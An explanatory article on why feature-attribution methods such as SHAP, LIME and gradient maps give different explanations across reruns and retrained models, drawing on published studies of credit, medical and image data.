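# Unstable explanations: how they can mislead users and hide a model's faults

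## Feature attributions and how they are used to audit a model

A feature attribution is a set of scores showing how much each input feature of a machine-learning model contributed to a particular output. For a credit model, the features might be income, savings and loan size; for an image model, they are usually pixels. Lenders, hospitals and public agencies use attributions to justify decisions to the people affected. Developers and outside reviewers use them to audit a model for faults such as bias or reliance on an irrelevant cue. A separate procedure, called the explainer, produces the scores by analyzing the finished model.

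Some explainers give a different answer each time they are run. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a loan applicant from a German credit dataset, named Alice in the paper, whom a model refuses with high confidence. In one run of SHAP, a widely used explainer, the three features with the largest scores for the refusal are the credit amount, her existing credit lines and the duration of the loan. In another run, on the same model and application, they are her savings, her checking account and her credit history. The lists share no features, although only random choices inside SHAP changed between the runs. If Alice wants to apply again, the first list would lead her to borrow less and the second to save more. Anyone checking the model for faults has the same problem.

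### How explainers compute the scores

An attribution for an input with $d$ features is a list of scores $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_d$. A positive score means that the feature pushed the output up, and a negative score means that it pushed the output down. Every score requires a comparison. For example, measuring how much Alice's low savings contributed requires deciding what to compare them with. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace many of the disagreements between explainers to such choices and conclude that every method involves them.

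SHAP takes its rule from cooperative game theory, where the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a payoff among players in 1953. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied it to features. Take a subset $S$ of the features, known as a coalition. The features in $S$ keep the applicant's own values, and SHAP fills in the rest from a sample of other rows, the background data. The model's average output over these filled-in rows is the value $v(S)$. The score of feature $i$ is then

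$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where $N$ is the set of all features. The bracket is the change that feature $i$ makes when it joins the coalition $S$, and the fraction turns the sum into an average over every order in which the features could join. The scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the applicant and its average output on the background data.

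A case with two features shows the arithmetic. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, consider a model that returns the smaller of its two inputs, $\min(x_1, x_2)$. Let the input be (1, 3) and let the background data consist of the single row (0, 0). With no features present the model returns 0. With only the first it returns min(1, 0) = 0, with only the second min(0, 3) = 0, and with both min(1, 3) = 1. With two features the fraction is always ½, so

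- $\phi_1 = ½(0 - 0) + ½(1 - 0) = ½$
- $\phi_2 = ½(0 - 0) + ½(1 - 0) = ½$

If the background row is (0, 3) instead, the first feature alone raises the output to min(1, 3) = 1, and the scores become 1 and 0. With both rows in the background, the scores are ¾ and ¼. All three calculations use the same model and input, and each result is exact.

Real explainers also approximate the scores, because an exact score needs $2^{d-1}$ coalitions for each feature. The common Kernel SHAP variant evaluates a limited number of coalitions and estimates the scores with a weighted linear regression. Both the choice of background rows and the choice of coalitions can therefore be random. Ten features form 1,024 coalitions, few enough to evaluate them all, but the sixteen features in Alice's dataset form 65,536. Running SHAP with the same seed, a number that fixes the random choices, normally reproduces the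 result, but that result is still only one of many possible draws.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), described in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), approximates the model around one input with a simpler model that a person can read. For a text, LIME deletes random subsets of the words, often thousands of times, and records the model's output for each altered copy. For an image, it greys out random patches of similar pixels. It then fits a linear model that predicts the output from the words or patches that remain, giving more weight to copies closer to the original and allowing only a few non-zero coefficients. These coefficients are the attribution, and they can vary between runs because the deletions are random. Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method fairly robust to this noise because of the weighting, but *Why Should You Trust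 My Explanation?* (2019) lists the sampling step among the sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

The gradient with respect to a feature is the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes very slightly. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) used gradients to draw saliency maps, in which the brightness of each pixel shows how strongly the predicted class's score responds to changes in that pixel. A plain gradient map takes one backward pass through the network and involves no sampling, so the same network and image give the same map every time. The map can still be wrong. Sundararajan and colleagues give the function $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, so the only feature in the model gets no credit for an output that it alone produced.

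Pixel-level maps also tend to be noisy. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes Grad-CAM, which works on a late layer of the network, where each channel is a coarse grid showing where a visual pattern appears. Grad-CAM averages each channel's gradients into a weight, sums the weighted grids and keeps the positive part as a heatmap. The calculation also involves no random choice.

Integrated Gradients deals with the flat stretch by looking at more than one point. The user picks a baseline input $x'$, such as a black image, and the method accumulates gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input $x$:

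$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, so the single feature in the example above gets its full credit of 1. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient evaluations approximate the integral. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), Integrated Gradients assigns the whole score to $x_1$ because it is the smaller input all along the line, whereas the Shapley formula gave ½ to each. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer to the other is somewhat subjective. The method is deterministic with a fixed baseline, but averaging over baselines drawn from the training data reintroduces randomness.

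### What an auditor looks for

An auditor typically reads an attribution as a ranked list of features and checks those near the top. A large score for a protected trait such as age or race suggests that the trait plays a substantial role in the decision, which, as Hwang and colleagues note, may raise legal or ethical concerns. A large score for a postcode can also be a warning, because a postcode can indicate ethnicity. A feature that carries information about a protected trait is called a proxy.

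The auditor also looks for cues that are irrelevant to the task. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. Its 94% accuracy on messages it had not seen in training did not reveal any such cues, but LIME showed that for one message it relied on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

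If a suspicious feature does not rank near the top, auditors also tend to conclude that the model does not depend on it much. For a feature that ranks third in one run and seventh in the next, the result of this check would depend on which run the auditor happened to see.

A spurious signal, or shortcut, is an input cue that predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task. In a well-known case, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, 2018) trained neural networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Of the Mount Sinai images, 34.2% carried a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random image with pneumonia above a random one without it (0.5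 is chance). Because the pneumonia rates differ so much, ranking patients by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861. The network trained on both sets reached 0.931 on new images from the same two institutions, but only 0.815 on images from a third institution in Indiana.

Zech and colleagues tested whether the difference between hospitals was responsible by assembling training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the two sites. When both sites had the same pneumonia rate, the AUC was 0.739 on images from those sites and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the training sites and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because that dataset held only 39 pneumonia cases, but the pattern fits a network that uses the hospital to predict pneumonia.

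The images contain many clues to the hospital they came from. A separate network, trained to name the hospital, was right for 99.95% of the NIH images, and its heatmaps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. Later accounts often confuse the two networks. In *Agree to Disagree*, for instance, Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021) write that the pneumonia model learned to detect regions such as the token. But the heatmaps came from the hospital network, and Zech and colleagues had only the pneumonia network's performance as evidence of what it had learned. They also divided NIH images into 49 regions and found that, on average, about 36 of them were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. A signal spread over most of the image is much harder to spot on a heatmap than a token in the corner.

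### Why two attributions can differ

Rerun variation is the change in an attribution when someone runs the explainer again on the same model and input, as with Alice. Retraining variation is the change when someone retrains the model on the same data with different random choices, such as the starting weights or the order of the training examples, and then explains the new model. Retraining variation can affect every explainer, even one with no randomness of its own, because the underlying model has changed. Watson and colleagues studied it in networks with identical architecture. Hwang and colleagues call both kinds of variation "explanation multiplicity" and compare them by varying the training seed and the explainer seed separately.

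Attributions can also be inconsistent because of the choice of explainer or small changes to the input. Practitioners often find that different explainers disagree about the same prediction, as SHAP and Integrated Gradients do on $\min(x_1, x_2)$. Attributions can also shift when a photograph is rotated or compressed. *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* (Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar, 2026) measures this sensitivity only on pairs of images that the model assigns to the same class, on the grounds that an explanation should change when the prediction does.

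In both of those cases, somebody has changed the method or the input. Attributions can also vary when the method is rerun or the model is retrained, even if nobody changes the method or the input. An auditor who sees one attribution of one trained model cannot tell from it whether another run or another training would have produced a different list, so these two kinds of variation matter most to whether chance can conceal a fault.

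### Stability and faithfulness

An attribution is stable if it stays much the same across reruns or retraining. It is faithful if it correctly reflects what the model it explains computes. An attribution can have either property without the other.

| Attribution | What the auditor sees | How it can arise |
|---|---|---|
| Stable and faithful | The same features lead each time, and the model does rely on them | Exact Shapley values with a fixed background, on a model that relies on the same features after each retraining |
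| Stable and unfaithful | The same features lead each time, but the model relies on others | A plain gradient at a point where the function is flat |
| Unstable and faithful | The leading features change along with the model | Retrained networks that reach similar accuracy by using different cues |
| Unstable and unfaithful | The leading features change for reasons that lie in the explainer | LIME with too few samples, on a model that no linear approximation fits |

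Repeating the run does not show an auditor whether a stable attribution is faithful, because a stable attribution comes back unchanged either way. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar say of their own benchmark that a method can be perfectly stable and still point to irrelevant features every time. SHAP can behave similarly. When Hwang and colleagues replaced the random background rows with cluster centres, the reruns agreed much better, but in many settings the scores moved further from those obtained with the full training data.

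Instability does not prove that an attribution is wrong. Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024) point out in *Why do explanations fail?* that a model's behaviour may change abruptly around an input, in which case faithful explanations of two very similar inputs should differ. Reruns of SHAP can also differ without being wrong. In the two-feature case above, the scores (½, ½) and (1, 0) were each correct for a different background row. A claim that a SHAP attribution is faithful is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the background data.

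### Measuring how far two attributions agree

Top-k overlap compares only the k features with the largest scores, usually ignoring the sign. The Jaccard index divides the number of features that appear in both lists by the number that appear in at least one. Suppose one run ranks income, savings and age highest, and another ranks income, savings and loan duration highest. The lists share two of four features, so the top-3 Jaccard index is 2/4 = 0.5. For Alice it is 0/6 = 0. With k = 3, the index can take only four values (0, 0.2, 0.5 and 1), and the order within the top three does not affect it. Some papers report the Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the index, so that higher numbers mean more disagreement.

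Spearman rank correlation compares the whole ordering. It is the ordinary correlation between the features' ranks in the two attributions. It is 1 for identical orderings, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for exact reversal. The two measures can differ widely for the same pair of attributions. If two rankings of sixteen features differ only in that the third and fourth are swapped, the rank correlation is 0.997, but the top-3 Jaccard index is 0.5. The Jaccard index is more relevant to an auditor who reads only the top three features.

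For heatmaps, researchers often use the structural similarity index, or SSIM, which came from the comparison of images. It moves a small window across both maps and compares what lies inside it:

$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{2 m_A m_B + a}{m_A^2 + m_B^2 + a} \times \frac{2 s_{AB} + b}{s_A^2 + s_B^2 + b}$$

The first fraction compares the brightness of maps A and B within the window, and the second compares their contrast and pattern. Here $m_A$ and $m_B$ are the mean brightness of each map, $s_A^2$ and $s_B^2$ the variances, $s_{AB}$ the covariance, and $a$ and $b$ small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical maps score 1. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar use windows of 11 by 11 pixels and first rescale each map to run from 0 to 1, so a heatmap counts as unchanged if all its scores double.

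## Different explanations from the same model and the same input

SHAP and LIME estimate each feature's score from random samples, much as an opinion poll estimates a party's support. A second sample gives slightly different estimates. If two features have similar scores, a slight difference can swap their ranks, and someone who reads only the top of the list may see a different feature.

### The random steps in SHAP

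SHAP first draws a sample of background data. If the sample happens to include many people with large savings, an applicant's low savings look worse by comparison and receive a larger score. The other features' scores depend on the same rows, so one unusual sample can raise some scores and lower others.

Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, measured this effect on a neural network that predicts deaths among intensive care patients. They drew a new background 100 times at each of several sizes, from 100 rows (the number that SHAP's documentation suggests) to 1,000. Using 1,000 rows instead of 100 cut the variance of the scores by a factor of 5 to 23, depending on the feature. Sampling theory predicts a factor of about 10.

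Kernel SHAP also samples the coalitions it evaluates. Each coalition $S$ gives one equation, which sets the average output $v(S)$ equal to the average output with no features present plus the scores of the features in $S$. The regression finds the scores that fit these equations best. If the model has no interactions between features, one set of scores satisfies all the equations, and any large enough sample of coalitions gives those scores. But if, for example, low savings matter only for large loans, the equations conflict, and the best fit depends on which coalitions are in the sample.

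### How sampling error reverses a ranking

A linear model shows how the choice of background rows reaches the ranking. Its output is a weighted sum of the features, so there are no interactions and the choice of coalitions has no effect. The Shapley formula reduces to

$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - m_i)$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of feature $i$, $x_i$ is the applicant's value and $m_i$ is the mean of that feature in the background data. Only $m_i$ is random. With $n$ background rows, the standard error of the score (the typical size of its sampling error) is $|w_i|\,s_i/\sqrt{n}$, where $s_i$ is the standard deviation of the feature.

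Suppose two features have true scores of 0.50 and 0.45, and each score has a standard error of 0.10 with 100 background rows. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the gap between the scores is $\sqrt{0.10^2 + 0.10^2} = 0.141$, so the true gap of 0.05 is 0.35 standard errors. If the estimated gap is normally distributed, about 36% of runs put the features in the wrong order. Two runs disagree when exactly one of them has the wrong order, which happens with probability 2 × 0.36 × 0.64, or about 46%, compared with 50% if chance alone decided the order.

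| Background rows | Standard error of each score | One run reverses the order | Two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 36% | 46% |
| 400 | 0.05 | 24% | 36% |
| 1,600 | 0.025 | 8% | 14% |
| 6,400 | 0.0125 | 0.2% | 0.5% |

Halving the standard error takes four times as many rows, and so four times the computing time. If the two true scores were equal, no number of rows would settle their order. When features are correlated, the gap between their scores can vary less than the table suggests. For example, if people with high incomes also tend to have large savings, and both features have positive weights, the errors in the two scores tend to go in the same direction and partly cancel when one score is subtracted from the other.

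### The random steps in LIME

LIME draws new altered copies of the input each time it runs, and *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020) explains that this can lead to a different linear model. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) describes a second random step for tabular data. LIME sorts the values of a numerical feature into bins and samples a bin for each copy. It then draws a random value from within the bin, because the model being explained needs an actual number.

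The effective sample can be much smaller than the number of copies. *Green LIME* (2025) notes that many copies lie so far from the original that their weight is barely above zero. These copies take up computing time but hardly affect the fit.

LIME's limit on the number of features in the explanation can make the instability worse. *S-LIME* (Zhou, Hooker and Wang, 2021) analyzes LASSO, the form of regression usually used to choose these features. LASSO adds features one at a time, picking the one that correlates most strongly with the part of the output not yet explained. When two candidates are nearly tied, the random copies determine which one enters first. That choice changes what remains to be explained, so it also affects the later picks.

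Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest of 500 trees on breast cancer data and ran LIME 100 times on the same test case. Each run used 1,000 altered copies and selected five features. Only three features appeared consistently, and even their order varied. This was one case chosen at random, so it does not show how common the problem is. Their mathematical analysis is more general. As in the linear example, the sampling error of the gap between two candidate features shrinks with the square root of the number of copies, so distinguishing close candidates requires a very large number of copies. Their method for choosing this number has an upper limit because two equally important features might otherwise keep it running indefinitely.

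Users have a practical reason to keep the sample small. According to *BayLIME* (2020), LIME spends most of its running time querying the model, so the best way to speed it up is to make fewer queries. This also makes the explanations less consistent. *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (2023) tested LIME on three text classifiers, varying the number of copies around the default of 5,000. On film reviews, small changes in the number produced very different explanations once it fell below 4,000.

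### How often SHAP reruns disagree

Hwang and colleagues measured how much SHAP explanations vary between runs, using four datasets and five types of model. Three types use decision trees (a single tree, a random forest and XGBoost), and two are neural networks (a multilayer perceptron and the FT-Transformer, a transformer for tabular data). They ran SHAP five times on each test case, with 100 background rows and a new background seed each time. Comparing every pair of runs gave ten comparisons per test case, or 1,980 per model for the 198 test cases in the German credit dataset.

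To compare the effects of the two kinds of seed, they added a set of runs in which they retrained the model with a new seed and kept the explainer's settings the same.

| Dataset | What the model predicts | Features | Test cases | Coalitions evaluated | Larger source of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | Good or bad credit risk | 16 | 198 | 1,024 of 65,536 | Model seed |
| Diabetes | Onset of diabetes | 8 | 79 | All 256 | Model seed |
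| ACS Income | Income above $50,000 | 8 | 9,192 | All 256 | Explainer seed |
| Give Me Some Credit | Serious payment problems within two years | 10 | 9,000 | All 1,024 | Explainer seed |

The model seed usually mattered more on the two small datasets, although not for every type of model. A plausible reason is that retrained models differ less when the training set is large, while the explainer still works from only 100 background rows. Hwang and colleagues caution that their comparison does not establish an effect of dataset size. On German Credit, the seed setting for the coalitions did not control all of Kernel SHAP's internal randomness, so some explainer noise may have entered the runs that were meant to vary only the model.

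Hwang and colleagues used randomized baselines to judge whether two runs differed by a lot. For top-3 overlap, they generated pairs of rankings by randomly perturbing a common order with a Mallows model, in which a ranking becomes less likely with every pair of features that is out of order. The baseline was the average Jaccard distance between the two rankings over 20,000 trials. For Euclidean distance (the square root of the summed squared differences between the scores), the baseline was the typical distance between two random ways of dividing a total score of 0.4 among the features. They tried several settings for each baseline and counted a comparison as above baseline if it exceeded the lowest value.

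The two measures gave opposite impressions. For the FT-Transformer with randomly drawn background rows, 24 to 49% of comparisons were above the baseline for top-3 overlap, depending on the dataset, while the figure for Euclidean distance rounded to 0%.

Part of this contrast comes from the baselines. The top-3 baseline for German Credit is a Jaccard distance of 0.298, but replacing just one of the top three features gives a distance of 0.5, so any change in the set counts as above baseline. The Euclidean baseline, about 0.13 for German Credit, is much harder to exceed. Hwang and colleagues describe the baselines as yardsticks, not statistical tests with a known false-alarm rate, and they chose the settings partly to match the variation they had observed. The 24 to 49% is best read as the share of run pairs in which the top three features differed.

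The top feature can also change between runs, and counting these changes requires no baseline. For the FT-Transformer on Give Me Some Credit, the top feature differed in 42.9% of run pairs, and 67.7% of the people in the test set had at least two different top features across the five runs. On German Credit and Diabetes, it differed in only 4.4% and 5.9% of pairs. For someone who reads only the top feature, this instability is a serious problem on Give Me Some Credit and a modest one on the other two datasets.

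Larger backgrounds made the explanations more stable, as the linear example would suggest. On Give Me Some Credit, the share of pairs with a different top three fell from 49% with 100 rows to 19% with 1,600. With the whole training set as the background, the share for Diabetes rounded to zero. On German Credit, 9 to 13% of pairs still differed for the two neural networks under three of the four ways of choosing rows. Since the background no longer varied in those runs, the remaining differences came from the choice of coalitions. Kernel SHAP evaluated all of them for Diabetes but fewer than 2% for German Credit.

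Hwang and colleagues also ran a test on a heart arrhythmia dataset with 278 features, limiting each explanation to ten non-zero scores. The top three features differed in 78 to 84% of pairs of explanations. The dataset and settings both differ from those in the main experiment, so the result does not isolate the effect of having many features.

### Confident predictions

Explanations can be unstable even when the model is confident. Hwang and colleagues compared confident predictions, with a probability of at least 0.9 or at most 0.1, with uncertain ones, between 0.4 and 0.6. The top three features also changed for confident predictions, and on Give Me Some Credit, the rankings for several types of model varied at least as much for confident predictions as for uncertain ones. This may be because the scores for confident predictions are often small and close together. The sampling errors are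 smaller too, but they can still be large enough to reorder the features.

Alice, the applicant whose two explanations shared no top-three features, is one of these confident cases. The FT-Transformer gave her a 94% probability of being a bad credit risk. Across five runs, her credit amount ranked anywhere from first to sixth and her existing credit lines from second to eleventh. No feature was in the top three in more than three of the five runs. But her case is extreme. For the median applicant in the dataset, three features reached the top three in at least four of the five runs.

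### A stable background that gives different scores

Hwang and colleagues tried replacing the random background rows with 100 cluster centres from K-Means, a method that groups similar training rows and represents each group by its centre. On Diabetes and Give Me Some Credit, they compared the scores with a reference that used the whole training set. Reruns agreed with each other better than when random rows were used, but the scores were often further from the reference.

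The reason is that when a model has interactions, its output at an average row can be quite different from its average output over the rows being replaced. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ and the input (1, 3), the background rows (0, 0) and (0, 3) together give scores of ¾ and ¼. Their centre, (0, 1.5), gives 1 and 0 on every run when used as the only background row. Hwang and colleagues round each coordinate of a centre to a value that occurs in the data, but the resulting combination may still not occur in the training set.

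The evidence on this point is weaker for the neural networks than for the tree models. For a given input, the SHAP scores plus the model's average output on the background should equal the model's output, whichever background is used. These totals matched for the tree models, but for the FT-Transformer on Give Me Some Credit they differed by up to 0.216 between the runs with a sampled background and the reference runs. Some of the distance from the reference may therefore have a cause other than the background.

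Hwang and colleagues also tested a method that compresses the training data into a small representative sample. On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, it reduced the share of pairs of runs with different leading features from 42.9% to 32.0%, but overall its reruns varied about as much as those using random rows.

### Heatmaps that change with the seed or the settings

In an earlier study, *SAM*, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) found similar instability in image explanations. They examined seven attribution methods on 1,735 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. They used two ordinary networks, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, and versions of both trained to resist small adversarial changes to the pixels. All four networks classified every photograph correctly.

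When LIME's map from one seed was compared with its maps from four others, the average SSIM was 0.56 for ResNet-50 and 0.59 for GoogLeNet. Meaningful-Perturbation starts from a random mask and searches for the smallest area that it can blur to lower the network's confidence in its answer. Different starting masks gave an average SSIM of 0.72 for ResNet-50 and 0.95 for the version trained to resist adversarial changes. That training did not consistently make LIME's maps more stable, perhaps because LIME greys out whole patches instead of changing individual pixels slightly.

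Settings that the user chooses can matter more than the seed. Sliding Patch moves a grey square across the image and records how much the network's confidence drops at each position. Bansal and colleagues tried it on a picture of a tennis ball 84 pixels wide. Patches of 5, 17 and 29 pixels gave blank maps, because covering so little of the ball hardly affected the prediction. When the ball was 19 pixels wide, large patches highlighted an area bigger than the ball. The right patch size depends on the size of the object the network is using, which the user does not know in advance. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, and its maps changed with the number of copies. More smoothing also made the maps of two different networks look more alike.

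Bansal and colleagues then tested whether these changes affected the explanations' accuracy. One of their measures was localization error, which is how poorly a map picks out the main object in the photograph. For LIME on ResNet-50, the average error was 0.30, but the error for a single photograph typically varied by 0.16 from seed to seed. Localization error reflects accuracy only if the network relies on the object. If the network relied on the background instead, a faithful map would score badly.

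The variation nearly disappears in an average over the whole dataset. If the errors for different photographs vary independently, their mean over 1,735 photographs changes by only about $0.16/\sqrt{1735} = 0.004$ between seeds. LIME would therefore look almost unaffected by the seed in a table of average accuracy, although changing the seed could produce a very different map for a single photograph. Averages do reveal changes that shift the results for most photographs in the same direction. On another accuracy test, changing the number of patches that LIME uses moved the dataset average about 130 times as much as changing the seed did.

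### How a measure can conceal a changed ranking

Euclidean distance measures how far the scores move, so it can be small even when two features change places in the ranking. In the linear example with 1,600 background rows, the typical distance between two runs is 0.05, about 7% of the length of the attribution vector, yet the order of the two features differs in 14% of run pairs.

Alice's explanations show that a ranking can change considerably without producing an unusually large Euclidean distance. In all ten pairs of her runs, the two top-3 sets differed. Yet even if the six features that Hwang and colleagues list for her all moved across their full observed ranges between the same two runs, they would together contribute a distance of about 0.14, barely above the baseline of 0.13. For someone with smaller scores, the distance may be unable to exceed the baseline. If the absolute scores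 in each of two runs add up to 0.05, the distance between the runs cannot be more than 0.10, even if the ranking is completely reversed. Listing how often each feature reached the top three, as Hwang and colleagues do for Alice, makes such changes visible.

Other measures hide changes because they respond to something that all the explanations share. Bansal and colleagues also compared LIME maps by the direction of their edges. This similarity stayed high when the seed changed, even though SSIM fell well below 1. They suggest that this happens because LIME divides the image into patches. The outlines of the patches stay the same in every run, and only the scores inside them change.

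Yuan and colleagues applied two measures to the same rankings. They divided each ranking into quarters and used the Jaccard index to check whether the same features fell into each quarter. With 100 background rows, the index averaged 0.868. They then used a measure from machine translation to check whether neighbouring features stayed in the same order, and it averaged only 0.432. The two scales are not directly comparable, but the gap shows that features often changed places without leaving their quarter. The middle of the ranking was the least stable. The Jaccard index was 0.787 in the second quarter, compared with 0.903 in the first and 0.950 in the last.

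Rank measures also have flaws. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) measures the consistency of LIME by averaging the Spearman correlation over all pairs of runs. This average can miss changes at the top of the list, and it can fall merely because regions with scores near zero swap ranks. Two explanations can also rank the features identically but give them very different importance, so *BayLIME* adds a second measure for the size of the scores.

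The ranking for a whole dataset can also be much steadier than the rankings for individual people. *$\phi$-Table* (2025) compared overall SHAP rankings from samples of 50, 100 and 300 cases with rankings from up to 600, and found them already stable at the smaller sizes. An overall ranking averages the scores of many people, so errors that differ from one person to the next partly cancel. A lender could therefore publish a reliable list of the features that matter most across its applicants and still give an applicant like Alice reasons that change when it runs the explainer again.

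## Different explanations after the model is retrained

Training a neural network adjusts its weights until the outputs fit the labels. Many sets of weights fit about equally well, and random choices, such as the starting weights, determine which set a run reaches. Two runs can therefore produce networks that label nearly every input the same way but have different attributions.

### Why the same labels allow different attributions

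A classifier's label depends only on which side of a threshold its output falls. Its gradient depends on how steeply the output rises or falls around the input, which the labels only loosely constrain. In *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) prove this for any classifier that returns the sign of a function $h$. Given any unrelated function $g$ that is bounded, continuous and piecewise differentiable, there is another classifier that gives every input the same label but has the gradient of $g$ everywhere except in an arbitrarily thin band around the decision boundary.

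A case with one feature shows how the proof works. Let $h(x) = x$, so that the label is positive when $x$ is above 0, and let $g(x) = \sin x$, which stays between −1 and 1. The new function raises $g$ where the label is positive and lowers it where the label is negative:

$$\hat{h}(x) = \begin{cases} \sin x + 1.1 & \text{if } x > 0 \\ \sin x - 1.1 & \text{if } x < 0 \end{cases}$$

The upper line never falls below 0.1 and the lower line never rises above −0.1, so all the labels stay the same. Adding a constant does not change a slope, so the gradient of $\hat{h}$ is $\cos x$. At $x = 3$, the gradient of $h$ is 1 and that of $\hat{h}$ is −0.99, so the feature pushes the output up according to the first attribution and down according to the second. To remove the jump at 0, the proof shrinks $\hat{h}$ steadily to zero inside the thin band.

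A second feature makes the problem worse. Suppose the label still depends only on whether $x_1$ is above 0, but $g$ is $\sin x_2$. Away from the boundary, the gradient is 0 for $x_1$ and $\cos x_2$ for $x_2$, so a gradient map highlights only the feature that doesn't affect the label. SHAP and Integrated Gradients do better if they compare the input with a point on the other side of the boundary. For the input (1, 1) and the baseline (−1, 0), with a very thin band, both attribute about 2.2 to $x_1$ and 0.84 to $x_2$.

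The theorem shows that such classifiers exist, but training might never produce one. It also keeps only the labels the same, so the probabilities can differ. If two models gave the same probability for every possible input, they would also have the same gradients, but training constrains the probabilities only at the training examples.

Ordinary models can also disagree without any such construction. Brunet, Anderson and Zemel, in *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions* (2022), calculate how much a linear model's weights can vary while its mean squared error stays within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum. If the features are independent and there is no regularization, the weight of a feature with variance $s^2$ can differ from its best value by up to $\sqrt{\varepsilon / s^2}$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and a variance of 1, that is 0.1, so a feature whose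 best weight is 0.05 can have any weight from −0.05 to 0.15. With a variance of 0.04, the weight can move by 0.5 in either direction. Correlation between features widens the range. SHAP scores in a linear model are proportional to the weights, so a feature's score changes sign whenever its weight does, even though each score is exactly right for its own model.

### How much gradient maps change

Black and colleagues also measured how much retrained networks differ in practice. They trained 500 networks on each of five tabular datasets, changing only the seed for the starting weights, and compared the gradient maps of every pair among 24 of them (276 pairs). In a second experiment, they removed one row of the training data instead of changing the seed. For comparison, they measured how similar the maps for different inputs are within a single network. The table shows the average share of the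 top five features that two maps had in common.

| Dataset | What the network predicts | New seed | One training row removed | Different inputs, same network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure | Seizure from a brain recording | 12% | 25% | 14% |
| German Credit | Good or bad credit risk | 27% | 49% | 20% |
| Warfarin | Dose of a blood thinner | 67% | 92% | 37% |
| Taiwanese Credit | Good or bad credit risk | 76% | 91% | 55% |
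| Adult | Income above $50,000 | 83% | 89% | 46% |

On German Credit, the dataset that Alice comes from, two networks' maps for the same applicant shared on average only 1.35 of their top five features, compared with 1.0 for one network's maps for different applicants. For one test applicant that Black and colleagues plot, some features pushed the prediction in opposite directions in different networks. On every dataset in the table, a new seed changed the maps more than removing a training row did.

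The low figures for German Credit and Seizure need some caution. German Credit has only 1,000 applicants, and for 57% of those in the test set, at least two of the 24 networks gave different labels, so some of the disagreement between explanations may come from changed predictions. The Seizure data consist of 178 consecutive readings from a brain recording. Neighbouring readings carry much the same information, so a small shift along the recording can replace all of the top five.

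The high figures also need a baseline. The figure for Taiwanese Credit is 76%, but even maps for different customers in the same network share 55%. Much of the agreement arises because a few features rank high for most customers.

### The chest X-ray study and its measure of consistency

Watson and colleagues trained networks on two image collections, MNIST (a standard set of handwritten digits) and a set of 77,483 chest X-rays, 47.2% of them labelled as showing edema (fluid in the lungs). They changed the seed or the order of the training data and, in some MNIST runs, the dropout rate, which is the share of a network's units switched off at random during training. They report an average consistency of about 33% for deep networks, against 94% for support vector machines, an older type of classifier.

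These percentages do not mean that 33% or 94% of the features agreed. For each pair of retrained models, Watson and colleagues trained a logistic regression to tell from an attribution which of the two models it came from. If $M$ is the accuracy of that classifier and $\alpha$ is the number of pairs, the consistency is

$$C = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha} \sum_{\text{pairs}} 2\,\lvert M - 0.5 \rvert$$

Consistency is 1 when a classifier does no better than a coin toss and 0 when it is always right. The accuracies below follow from the published consistencies.

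| Model | Images | Explainer | Average accuracy of the classifier | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | Digits | SHAP | 53% | 0.94 |
| Convolutional network | Digits | SHAP | 97% | 0.07 |
| ResNet18 | Digits | SHAP | 100% | 0.00 |
| DenseNet-121 | Chest X-rays | SHAP | 83% | 0.33 |
| DenseNet-121 | Chest X-rays | Integrated Gradients | 92% | 0.17 |

The main comparison is therefore between networks trained on X-rays and support vector machines trained on digits. The gap is wider on the digits alone, because single networks scored between 0 and 0.07.

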